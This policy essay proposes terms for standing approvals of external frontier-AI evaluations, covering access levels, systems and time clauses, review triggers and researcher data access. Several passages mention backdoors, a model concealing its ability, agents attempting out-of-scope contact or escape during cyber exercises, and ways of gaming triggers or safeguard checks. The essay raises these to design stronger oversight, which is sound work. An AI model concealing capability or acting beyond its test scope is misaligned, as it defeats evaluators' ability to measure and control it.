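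The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, check the evaluations. Agencies would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres get their money from the government rather than from developers, so they would be better at finding technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

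Some observers still see the order as progress. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that any workable mandatory system would have to be built on a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities. That may be true, but the government can keep a benchmark classified without hiding the rest of the process. Similarly, the nonprofit could publish its approval and keep its question bank private.

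### Britain's voluntary access

A new model can easily fall outside an informal arrangement. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute, for example, although similar US organisations got access for testing, according to a Financial Times report that Kelly (2026) describes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to include international partners as soon as possible. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

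A US official later told Politico that reviewing models before foreign partners saw them had been "our policy with every new frontier model". This is hard to reconcile with Jones's account that the institute tested OpenAI's Astra the week OpenAI released it, even though the company had given the model a "critical" cyber rating. US officials may have finished their own review of Astra first, or they may have applied the policy less consistently than the official suggested. Either way, the institute could not have predicted its access from how dangerous a model was.

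Missing one model does more damage to a long-running programme than to a single study. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains that the institute has given models the same cyber tests since 2023, so it can compare new systems directly with old ones. If a developer withholds a model before its public release, the institute can still test the released version afterwards, but it can't do that with Mythos 5.1, which ordinary customers can't buy.

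The White House reportedly reversed its request in October, but the rule behind it stayed unclear. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that nobody outside the process could tell whether the unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. British testers had regained access without learning what might cause them to lose it again.

### Three levels of access

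Once an approval covers a model, it still has to say what the evaluator can do with it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each of which includes everything in the level above it in this table:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Testing time | When it may suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: black-box | Questions and answers, chain of thought, training checkpoints, versions trained without refusals, and filters on or off | Hidden instructions, broad facts about training data, and details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
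| 2: grey-box | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks words, the probabilities behind its answers, and filter responses | Tool settings and detailed methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| 3: white-box | The model's internal calculations, unrestricted methods of fine-tuning, and full access to filters | Detailed contents of datasets and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the results |

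The levels measure how much of the system an evaluator can see and change, not how dangerous the access is. Level 1 includes a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. A thief could do more damage with that model than with the answer probabilities of a fully protected model, even though the probabilities belong to level 2.

Deeper access can save time. Suppose a model chooses the right answer to a multiple-choice question 60% of the time. An evaluator who asks the question 100 times gets an estimate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, since √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049. If the evaluator can see the probability the model assigns to each answer, a single query may be enough to get the 60%. The saving is smaller for models that reason at length before answering, because different reasoning can lead to different probabilities. Seeing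 probabilities helps very little when the answer is a laboratory plan several pages long.

Some problems are also very hard to find without access to a model's internals. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. An evaluator could ask the model thousands of questions and never include the trigger. Extra documents about the model wouldn't make up for the lack of internal access.

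Deeper access also increases the risks. Researchers have used answer probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, and access to internal calculations could help someone reconstruct parts of the model. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and letting evaluators send only approved types of requests.

### What the European code expects

Charnock and colleagues designed the levels around the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't specify exactly what that means. Charnock and colleagues match the code's references to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods to levels 1, 2 and 3. This is their interpretation, and they caution that the code leaves room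 for disagreement.

For monitoring after release, the code's signatories agree to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models, to the versions with the fewest safeguards, and to chains of thought. They also agree to publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and not to train models on the tests without permission. The code makes an exception for models that are about as safe as, or safer than, ones already assessed.

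The promise about training matters more for a monthly programme than for a one-off test. If the nonprofit sends the same chemistry questions twelve times and the developer trains on them, later scores will improve even if the model's general knowledge of chemistry does not.

The 20 business days need some adjustment, however, because they fill a whole month. A nonprofit that took that long every time would never finish one run before the next began. It needs the full period when it first tests a new model and has to adapt its methods, but repeating a familiar test on a familiar model should take only days.

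### One approval for several depths

An approval that covers several levels of access would let the nonprofit respond quickly to a surprising result. If a model failed every chemistry question, the nonprofit might want to fine-tune it to check whether it was concealing its ability. With approval for only level 1, the nonprofit would have to negotiate fine-tuning access while the release date approached.

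When one approval covers several levels of access, the deepest level tends to set the security requirements for all of them. A developer that might have let a small nonprofit run a simple question bank could demand secure premises and background checks because the same approval also allows fine-tuning. The nonprofit might then have broader access on paper but no money left for testing. Evaluators may also use the deepest access available for convenience, even when a test doesn't need it.

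Fine-tuning also raises the question of which models the approval covers, because it produces a new version of the model. Nobody has assessed a copy that the evaluator has trained on hazardous chemistry, even though the developer assessed the original. A standing approval for fine-tuning would let the evaluator create models that neither side had considered when they signed it.

The best compromise is one approval with a fixed depth of access for each test. This keeps monthly results comparable and lets the developer see why the evaluator needs each kind of access. Answer probabilities are useful for the nonprofit's question bank but unnecessary for its cyber exercises. The developer can disable only the chemistry filters for the chemistry tests and only the cyber filters for the cyber exercises, since neither requires every safeguard to be off. Fine-tuning and white-box access can remain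 separate decisions, under confidentiality and publication terms the parties have already agreed on.

### The systems clause

The third clause might read:

1. This approval covers every general-purpose model that the Developer offers to customers, plans to release, or uses widely among its own staff during the year, whatever its name. It includes models that do not exist when the parties sign.
2. If the Developer gives a model a higher risk rating than any model listed in the schedule, testing may start only after the Developer agrees in writing.
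3. The Developer provides each new model at least 20 working days before release. If it cannot, it gives the reason and the number of days available. If it changes the model after that, it provides the final version at least two working days before release so that the Evaluator can repeat its quickest tests.
4. For each run, the Developer supplies a fixed version with an identifier and a record of its instructions, settings and safeguards. It may change these during the run only for urgent security reasons, and it tells the Evaluator within one working day what changed and when.
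5. The Developer keeps each tested version available to the Evaluator for 90 days after the run.
6. The cyber exercises use a version with cyber safeguards off, and the chemistry tests use one with chemistry safeguards off. All other safeguards stay on. The Evaluator may read the chain of thought in every test, and answer probabilities in the question bank only.
7. Fine-tuning and white-box access need separate written approval. Any model that the Evaluator fine-tunes stays on the Developer's computers, and the Developer deletes it when the agreed work ends.
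8. The Developer does not train models on the Evaluator's questions, tasks or results without permission.
9. If the Developer withholds a covered model for any reason, it tells the Evaluator within two working days and says who made the decision, unless the law forbids this. The Evaluator may publish the fact that it did not test the model.

Under the ninth paragraph, an evaluator in a case like Mythos 5.1 would normally learn within days whether the company or the government had made the decision, and could tell the public that its series of results had a gap.

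The third paragraph may be the hardest to negotiate because testing periods have been so short. A developer might be more willing to accept it if the nonprofit started on an unfinished version, because the testing could then run alongside the developer's own final work instead of delaying the release.

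## When an approval should expire and what should reopen it early

The reasons behind an approval can stop being true within a year. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had judged open internet access an acceptable risk when it tested the hacking skills of earlier models. After the incident of July 2026, AISI admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the old permission remained only in the programme where agents were practising cyberattacks.

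An expiry date requires a new decision by a fixed day. A re-approval trigger is an event, such as the arrival of a more capable model, that requires that decision sooner. Either could have made the institute reconsider internet access before July.

### Why an approval needs both

An expiry date does nothing about changes that happen soon after signing. If the nonprofit's approval starts in January and the developer releases a much more capable model in February, the nonprofit could test that model ten times or more before anyone has to reconsider the terms.

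Fixed dates also encourage people to catch up on overdue work just before them. Nextgov's *IG finds lapses in DHS IT security* (2015) describes an audit of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The audit found that measures of security authorisation peaked during the annual reporting period and dropped in the following months. The inspector general saw this as a sign that the department's branches were not keeping their security documents up to date throughout the year.

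A trigger works only if somebody foresees the event, notices it and reports it. It can also miss gradual change. Suppose a new decision is required whenever a model scores more than 10% higher than the previous one on the nonprofit's cyber tests. If six releases in a row each raise the score by 9%, the latest model will score 68% higher than the original without any review. Comparing each model with the one in use at the last full review would solve this, because the second release would already be 19% ahead. A trigger can still miss changes that nobody measures, such as testers becoming careless, but a scheduled review gives somebody a chance to notice them.

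Drafters can find good triggers for reopening an approval by writing down the reason for each permission. AISI, for example, had not expected its agents to use their internet access against real people. If it had recorded that assumption beside the permission, the first sign of an agent contacting a stranger would have been an obvious reason to reopen the approval, and later reviewers would have known what to check.

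### Six months under the EU's AI Act

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act relies mainly on a time limit. It covers real-world tests of high-risk AI systems before they go on sale, outside the supervised schemes that the Act calls regulatory sandboxes. For example, a company might use real job applications to test software that ranks applicants. The system's own provider runs these tests, so Article 60 doesn't apply to the nonprofit. But one approval can cover months of repeated use, much as a standing approval does.

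activeMind.legal's *Article 60* reproduces the original rules, which work as follows:

1. The provider submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator, in the country where the test will take place.
2. The authority approves the test and the plan. If it does not answer within 30 days, the law treats both as approved, unless national law does not allow approval by silence.
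3. The provider registers the test and normally gets informed consent from the people involved. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.
4. The test lasts no longer than it needs to, and at most six months.
5. The provider can extend it by up to six months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why it needs the time.

A provider can therefore test for a year without any official making a decision. For example, if it submits its plan on 1 March and hears nothing, it can start testing in April, notify the authority in September that it needs more time, and continue until the end of the following March.

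The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment to the Act, widened the range of products that providers can test this way. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* keeps approval by silence and the same time limits. The amendment also added Article 60a, which lets member states set up similar schemes for some other regulated products. Under these schemes, the provider and the authority must agree on the plan, so silence is not enough to start a test, but the provider can still extend one by giving notice.

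According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*, the amended provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026. No test under them can have reached its first six-month limit yet, so there is no record of how authorities treat extensions.

Article 60 also requires the provider to report any serious incident and either reduce the risk immediately or suspend the test until it has done so. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 76*, the authority can suspend or end the test or order changes to it, but must give its reasons and explain how the provider can challenge the decision. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, so a near miss like the AI Security Institute's might not count.

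The authority can also step in if it has other grounds to think a test breaks the rules. An unnecessary extension would break them, because a test may last only as long as it needs to. But the authority would have to justify stopping the test, whereas in a real renewal the provider would have to justify continuing it. Article 60 also has no explicit provision for reopening an approval when the system is updated during the test, although a large update might depart from the approved plan.

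Approval by silence is defensible because, without it, an understaffed authority could block a useful test indefinitely by not replying. The people in these tests have usually agreed to take part, and can withdraw and ask the provider to delete their data. Strangers whom an AI agent might attack have none of these protections, so approval by silence would be much harder to justify for the nonprofit's network exercises.

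The extension is harder to defend. After six months, the provider has test results, so the authority could make a far better decision than at the start. But Article 60 requires the provider only to explain why it needs more time, not to send those results.

Article 76 lets the authority waive the six-month limit for tests in a regulatory sandbox. This makes some sense, since officials already supervising a test have less need for a deadline to prompt a review. The authority can also waive the condition on protecting people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and it is less clear why closer supervision would justify that.

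### Ongoing authorisation in the United States

Every US federal computer system needs an "authorization to operate", a senior official's decision to accept the risk of running it. Agencies can drop the authorization's end date if they monitor the system closely enough. GovInfoSecurity's *Abolishing the Triennial Security Reauthorization Rule* reports that agencies had been slow to give up a 14-year-old requirement to reauthorise systems every three years, and that NIST issued a guide to help them change.

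NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) replaced that guide. Before a system can move to ongoing authorisation under the framework, an official must have authorised it after a complete review from scratch, and the agency must have a programme that monitors its security controls rigorously and often. The official then signs a new decision with no termination date.

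The official keeps reviewing the system, both at an interval the agency chooses (time-driven reviews) and immediately after certain events (event-driven reviews). NIST suggests events such as new information about threats, a rise in the number of problems found through monitoring, and significant changes to the system or its surroundings.

If an event raises the risk above what the agency is willing to accept, the system may need reauthorisation. Reauthorisation can range from updating a few documents to a review as thorough as the original. NIST tells agencies to examine only the controls affected by what changed and to reuse earlier results where possible, which keeps most reviews small.

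NIST also lists a change of authorising official. The new official reads the current evidence and, if the risk is acceptable, signs a decision explicitly accepting it. The official can also continue the old authorisation on new terms, but this cannot extend its end date. An AI developer could adopt the same rule. When its chief security officer leaves, the successor should read and sign the nonprofit's approval. Otherwise, people could keep running tests that nobody still at the company had agreed to.

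The nonprofit could not meet the conditions for removing the end date from its approval. NIST considers ongoing authorisation impractical unless automated tools do a substantial part of the monitoring. Software can check every minute whether a network barrier is working, but no comparable tool can determine whether next month's model will try to deceive a stranger. Where monitoring is not comprehensive enough, NIST lets the authorising official set a maximum period for the approval, which is the better approach for AI testing.

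### How well US agencies follow the rules

Agencies have sometimes kept running systems after their authorisations expired. Federal News Network reported that DHS was running 136 programmes with expired authorisations, some of them secret or top secret. HSToday reported that in fiscal year 2016 the department's branches were operating 79 unclassified systems with expired authorisations. The two counts cover different groups of systems, so they don't show whether the problem was shrinking.

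Staff probably depended on many of these systems every day, so it would have been hard to switch them off over late paperwork. An AI evaluation is easier to stop. The developer can issue access keys that stop working on the expiry date, so testing would end unless somebody acted to continue it.

Event-driven reviews have a different weakness, because the people who report a change often have to do the extra work it causes. In OWASP's *NIST SP 800-37r1 FPD Appendix F* (2009), a collection of comments on an early NIST draft, reviewer Walter Houser wrote that many people had come to treat no change as significant, largely to avoid reauthorisation. He warned that agencies might also delay valuable upgrades for the same reason, which would leave systems less secure.

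Another reviewer, Dan Philpott, objected that the draft covered any change with the "potential to affect" security, which could include almost anything anyone does on a computer. He proposed covering only changes likely to affect security, and NIST's 2018 definition is close to that. This makes pointless reviews less likely, but it also makes it easier for someone to argue that a change was unlikely to matter.

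The review rules can also go out of date. HSToday reported that the inspector general had told DHS to update its method for ongoing authorisation to match NIST's newer guidance. The department's handbook dated from November 2015, three years before NIST's 2018 framework.

The US military has gone further with a "continuous authority to operate", which an organisation gets by showing that it maintains security well enough to make traditional authorisations redundant. AFCEA's *U.S. Army Officials Launch New Way to Constantly Monitor Risks* reports that the Army took several years to develop the approach before applying its first projects to existing software. *Outpaced*, an analysis from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that reforms have not solved delays in the wider authorisation process despite more than a decade of attention. It attributes them to the underlying legal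 authorities, competing incentives and governance structures.

Most of these figures come from one department about ten years ago. They suggest that writing a date or a trigger into an approval achieves little unless someone has a reason to act on it, but they don't show that ongoing authorisation fails where monitoring is good.

### How often to review

The best interval between reviews depends on what a review costs and how quickly circumstances change. The following model is the author's illustration, and its figures are invented:

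- R, the cost of one review, is 5 staff-days.
- λ, the number of relevant changes in a year, is 3.
- h, the cost of leaving one change unreviewed for a year, is 60 staff-days. This might include spoiled results and repeated tests.
- T is the time between reviews, in years.

There are 1/T reviews a year, so they cost R/T. A change can happen at any point between two reviews, which means that it waits half the interval on average and costs hT/2. With λ changes a year, the total yearly cost is

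R/T + λhT/2.

Lengthening the interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its rate of change, −R/T² + λh/2, equals zero. Solving for T gives

T = √(2R/(λh)).

With these figures, T is √(10/180), or about 0.24 years, which is 12 weeks.

If triggers catch three quarters of the changes as soon as they happen, only 0.75 changes a year have to wait for a scheduled review. The review interval T is inversely proportional to the square root of λ, the yearly rate of changes that have to wait, so cutting λ to a quarter doubles T to about 24 weeks.

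The triggered reviews also cost something. If each takes 5 staff-days, 2.25 of them add 11.25 staff-days a year. The table includes this cost:

| Time between scheduled reviews | Yearly cost without triggers (staff-days) | Yearly cost with triggers (staff-days) |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 67.5 | 73.1 |
| Three months | 42.5 | 36.9 |
| Six months | 55.0 | 32.5 |
| One year | 95.0 | 38.8 |

Moving from quarterly reviews without triggers to six-monthly reviews with triggers saves 10 staff-days a year. Two false alarms a year would cancel that saving if each led to a full review, so the triggers have to produce few false alarms or the reviews they cause have to be short.

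Errors in the estimates add relatively little to the cost. If h were four times as high as estimated, the best interval would be half as long, but a developer that kept to the original interval would pay only 25% more than necessary.

Rare but very large losses affect the best interval much more. Suppose each unreviewed change also creates a 5% chance per year that an attack escapes from the simulated company network, which would cost the £5 million assumed earlier. The expected loss is £250,000 a year, or 500 staff-days if a staff-day costs £500. This raises h from 60 to 560, and the best interval falls to about four weeks without triggers and eight weeks with them.

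Even eight weeks could be too long, because the escape might happen in the first test after the change. In the model, a 5% chance of losing £5 million counts the same as a certain loss of £250,000, but a small nonprofit might survive losing £250,000 and not £5 million. If a change could lead to a loss on that scale, testing should stop until somebody has reviewed the change.

The model also assumes that changes happen independently and that every review catches them all. In practice, a new AI model may come with new tools and safeguards, and a tired reviewer can miss all three. More frequent reviews could lead reviewers to miss more, as Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts suggests.

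The model doesn't account for the fact that the nonprofit runs tests only once a month, so most changes can do no harm until the next run. If both sides confirm before each run that no trigger has occurred, they will catch every change that either side knows about and discloses. This check might take an hour a month.

### Choosing triggers that are hard to avoid

The developer and the evaluator both have reasons to avoid reopening an approval, since a review costs them time and may interrupt the tests. A useful trigger therefore depends on something that one side can measure and the other can check:

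| Event | How to measure it | How somebody could avoid the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Compare its risk rating and test scores with those of the model at the last full review | Call it an update, or prepare it to score just below the threshold |
| New tool for the model | Compare the settings for each run with a list of permitted tools | Add new functions to a tool already on the list |
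| Removed safeguard | Send the same set of forbidden requests before each run and count how many get through | Leave the safeguard on but loosen it, or adjust it to block the known requests |
| Incident | Search the logs for out-of-scope actions and keep a record of outside complaints | Record a near miss as a technical fault |
| Change of staff | Compare the people at work with the schedule of named staff | Keep an expert's name on the schedule while a junior colleague does the work |

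New models are the hardest to handle because the nonprofit can't know a model's score until it tests the model. It can run the safer tests first. If the chemistry question bank and the capture-the-flag exercises show a jump in ability, the nonprofit should get a new decision before running the exercise on the simulated company network. A low score can understate a model's ability, so the developer's own risk rating should also be able to reopen the approval.

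A safeguard can weaken without anybody switching it off. If a chemistry filter blocks 95 of 100 standard requests in March and 80 in April, it has weakened, even if its settings haven't changed. The nonprofit should keep some of the requests secret and replace them occasionally, because the developer could otherwise adjust the filter to catch them. When a test uses a version with chemistry safeguards off, only that version's other safeguards need this check.

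The approval should count an agent's attempts as incidents even when they cause no harm. If an agent tries to contact a stranger and a network barrier blocks it, one of the assumptions behind the approval may be wrong. But if every attempt stopped all testing, the evaluator's staff would be tempted to describe attempts as software faults. Pausing only the kind of test involved gives them less reason to hide what happened.

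Staff changes matter mostly when they remove expertise. Replacing one of six programmers probably doesn't justify a review, while losing the only chemist does. The approval could require a review when someone in a listed essential role leaves, or when total turnover since the last review exceeds a limit, such as a third of the listed staff.

Improvements to security should not reopen an approval. If adding a third network barrier led to a five-day review, the nonprofit would have the same reason to delay the barrier that Houser described in federal agencies. It can tell the developer about the barrier and continue testing.

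### Renewal and rollover

To renew an expiring approval properly, someone with the power to refuse must review new evidence and make a decision. If nobody decides, the approval ends, whereas an automatic rollover continues it unless someone objects. Article 60's extension is close to a rollover, and the UK Act on authorised testers does not even require an expiry date.

The evidence for a renewal should include the year's incidents and near misses, changes in models and staff, and any requests the developer refused. The developer can then ask whether it would grant the same approval to a new applicant today. Reviewing only what has changed takes less work, but it could miss a mistake in the original decision.

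Requiring a decision creates a risk for the evaluator, because a developer annoyed by a critical report could end the tests by doing nothing. This is harder to do quietly if the developer must give written reasons by a deadline. A short extension for the safest tests would help if the developer is just slow. The chemistry question bank could continue for another month at little risk, but the network exercises should stop on the expiry date.

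The expiry date should take the testing schedule into account. If the approval ended halfway through the testing period for an unreleased model, the nonprofit would have to negotiate a renewal as the release approached, when the developer would have the most to gain from delay. It is better to decide on renewal well before the approval ends.

### The time clause

The fourth clause might read:

1. This approval lasts twelve months from the date of signature. The Evaluator's access keys stop working when it ends.
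2. The schedule gives the reasons for each permission. The Developer checks whether they still hold every two months for the exercises on the simulated company network, and after six months for the other tests.
3. Before each monthly run, each party confirms in writing whether any event in this clause has occurred since the last run. The run does not start until both have replied.
4. The affected kind of test stops until the Developer makes a new decision if somebody removes or weakens a safeguard beyond what this approval allows, or if a model takes or attempts an out-of-scope action. This applies even if nobody comes to harm.
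5. The Evaluator runs the question bank and the capture-the-flag exercises first on every new model. If the model scores more than 10% above the model tested at the last full review, the other two tests wait for a new decision.
6. The Developer also reviews the approval if the Evaluator wants to give a model a new kind of tool, if the expert in charge of a test leaves, if a third of the listed staff have changed since the last review, or if a new officer takes over responsibility for this approval. A new tool waits for the decision. Other tests may continue for up to ten working days during the review.
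7. Each early review covers only the parts of the approval that the event affects. The Developer gives its decision and reasons in writing within ten working days. Changes that only strengthen security need notice but no review.
8. Two months before this approval ends, the Evaluator sends the Developer a summary of tests, incidents and changes. The Developer decides on renewal within one month and gives its reasons in writing. Silence does not renew this approval.
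9. If the Developer misses that deadline, the Evaluator may say so publicly, and may continue the question bank for one month after this approval ends. The Developer extends the access keys for that test only.

The ten-day limit in the seventh paragraph could use up half of a 20-day testing window, so the nonprofit should run its quick tests as soon as a new model arrives. If the new model scores 12% above the old one on day 2, the developer has until day 12 to decide, which leaves the nonprofit eight working days for the remaining tests.

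## Standing approval for repeated data collection

When the nonprofit's access keys stop working, it can't run more tests, but it keeps any data it has copied. That data may also concern people who never agreed to take part. Unlike a test question about poisons written by the nonprofit's own chemist, a real conversation about poisons comes from a stranger, who may also have mentioned an illness, an employer or a family quarrel.

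Suppose the nonprofit wants to know whether its chemistry and cyber tests resemble users' real requests. It could question the public chatbot every month, ask the developer for usage records, or recruit volunteers to share their conversations.

### Where the data comes from

Querying a public chatbot exposes the fewest people, because the researcher writes all the questions. Asking the same 100 questions every day produces 36,500 answers in a year, and those answers can still contain personal data. In 2025, a Norwegian man complained to his country's data protection authority that ChatGPT had falsely described him as the murderer of two of his sons. A researcher's archive could preserve a false claim like that long after the company had corrected it. The company's terms may also forbid automated querying.

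Internal usage records show what people do with a model when they don't expect a researcher to be reading. A developer can limit the intrusion by having software read the conversations instead of researchers. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic uses a model to summarise conversations, leave out private details and group the summaries by topic. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size. An outside evaluator who uses this method has to trust the developer's software to sort the conversations correctly.

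Volunteers can consent to sharing their own conversations, but they can't consent for the other people they mention. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected a million conversations for *WildChat* by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their transcripts. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) found identifying details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests in conversations of this kind. Someone who pastes in a colleague's email for translation has shared the colleague's details too. Volunteers are also a poor source of evidence about misuse, since few people would ask for help with a crime if they knew somebody was recording them.

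### How small facts add up

In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each user's name. New York Times reporters soon traced one number to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia by combining her searches, none of which identified her on its own.

Repeated data collection can make a user identifiable even if each month's records reveal little. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and each month's records reveal one new fact about a user, such as a town or a medical condition, that one user in 20 shares. If the facts are independent, about 50,000 users fit the description after one month, 2,500 after two and 125 after three. After five months, the expected number of other users who fit is 0.3. Someone who already knew those five facts about a neighbour could probably find the neighbour's conversations.

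The developer can prevent this build-up by giving each user a new random label every month, but researchers then can't follow one person's questions from harmless chemistry in March to something worrying in June, which may be what they want to study. An approver who reviewed each month's request separately could miss the risk of build-up, because every request would look as harmless as the first.

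### Who can get data under Article 40

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outside researchers a legal right to some company data. This right covers online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large", meaning they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers two ways to get data. They can ask a company directly for data that is already public on its service, in real time where technically possible, and they don't have to belong to a university to do so. For internal data, a regulator must approve them as "vetted researchers" for a specific project.

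Vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation, which can include a civil society group that does scientific research mainly to support its public interest mission. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their project must study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights, or study the measures companies take against those risks. They must also show that the data and the length of access are necessary and proportionate.

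The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out the procedure:

1. The team applies through an online portal. It describes the data, the planned research, the time frame, the privacy and security risks, and the measures against them.
2. The regulator in the company's EU home country decides within 80 working days, unless it gives reasons for needing longer.
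3. If it approves, the regulator sends the company a "reasoned request" with a date by which access must start, a date on which it ends, and the method of access.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or its protection of confidential information. The regulator has another 15 days to decide.
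5. A company that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator may decline to take part.

If every stage took the maximum time allowed, an application would take nearly eight months. Researchers can apply to the regulator in their own country instead, but that regulator gives only an initial assessment. Ireland's regulator decides most cases because most of the largest platforms have their EU headquarters there.

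### Whether one approval can cover a continuing feed

The delegated act has no explicit rule on continuous feeds, but one approval could probably cover a feed between two fixed dates. Article 40 lists databases and programming interfaces among the ways to provide access, and both can supply new data every day. The request needs a start and an end date, but nothing limits the number of deliveries in between. There is also no maximum period, so the length depends on what the team can justify.

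Extending the feed is much harder. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), the Irish regulator's non-binding guidance, researchers have to submit a new application to get more time, add team members, or use the same data in a second project. A study of several platforms needs a separate application for each platform. The company can ask the regulator to amend a request after approval, but researchers have no equivalent procedure.

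As a result, a standing approval can't adapt. To avoid a gap after twelve months of access, a team would have to reapply around month eight, with about a third of its data still to collect. This encourages researchers to ask at the start for the longest period they can defend, which is bad for privacy. Regulators could approve shorter periods if teams could renew with a short form and evidence of what they had found and how they had protected the data.

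### ChatGPT and AI search

Article 40 is only beginning to apply to AI chatbots. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot to be designated. The resulting duties apply from January 2027, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

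The designation is based on ChatGPT's 159.1 million EU search users. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that many conversations involve no web search, and that nobody has settled how far the duties extend to ordinary chat. They argue that chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators disagree, researchers might get records of how ChatGPT chooses news sources but not of how it answers someone in distress.

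The route for public data may also yield little, because a chatbot's answer, unlike a social media post, is normally visible to only one user. Researchers could ask for conversations that users have chosen to publish, but those are unlikely to be typical.

AI features in Google Search fell under the rules earlier because the search engine was already on the list. In the first week of the new procedure, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based nonprofit, asked for data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the results. One month's figure would be little help in judging the summaries' effect on news sites, but a monthly series could show whether visits were falling, and whether they fell further when Google changed the feature.

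### The first applications

By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and AI features were among the topics. The next day, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quoted a Commission official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained access.

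In September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators still hadn't approved any application for internal data, according to notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Twelve days earlier, Vermeulen and Lemoine had written that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access, but they may have meant its pending request.

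Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi describe one refusal in *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). Their team wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and the company's internal moderation guidelines. It applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and was refused on 19 February 2026. The application failed five of the seven conditions. The team hadn't justified its choice of data and time frame well enough. It also couldn't prove that its members worked at universities, because the documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator.

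Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves, because they treated the application like a grant proposal when it was a legal procedure that needed lawyers, security staff and data protection officers from the start. They also accept that such sensitive data calls for strict safeguards. But two universities with experience of a pilot scheme still failed, so a small nonprofit would probably find the procedure harder.

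Public data has also been difficult to get. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German centre for research on digital society, reports that researchers faced inconsistent forms, stalling and poor-quality data in the first year. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) record that the Commission preliminarily found both TikTok and Meta in breach of their duty to provide this data. The Commission has also fined X in a case that partly concerned researchers' access.

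### Standing approvals in research ethics

Medical researchers have used standing approvals for much longer. In the UK, an NHS research ethics committee can approve a research database for five years and then renew the approval. The approval can also cover later projects that use the database, so a team doesn't have to apply to an ethics committee if its project fits the agreed conditions. These usually require the database's managers to remove identifying details before releasing any data.

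UK Biobank holds health and genetic data from about 500,000 volunteers. Its ethics committee decides only on the rules for using the data, and staff check that each project researchers propose is health research in the public interest. This saves time while still limiting the purposes for which researchers can use the data. However, it relies heavily on the staff, who may want the data to be widely used.

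Revised US rules for federally funded research on people, known as the 2018 Requirements, became binding in January 2019. They ended automatic yearly review for most low-risk studies that qualify for a quicker review procedure, and for studies that have only data analysis left. A review committee can still require yearly review if it records its reasons. Researchers must still get approval before they change a study, and must report unexpected problems promptly.

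The same rules created "broad consent", under which a person agrees once to have their identifiable data stored and used in future research. If someone refuses, a committee can't later waive consent for the same data. Many institutions have avoided broad consent because they would have to track every refusal.

### What separate reviews cost and catch

Reviewing low-risk research separately at each site can take a lot of staff time. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) sought approval for one observational study at 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Getting approval took about 4,680 staff hours over 19 months, or 109 hours per clinic. One committee exempted the study, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky.

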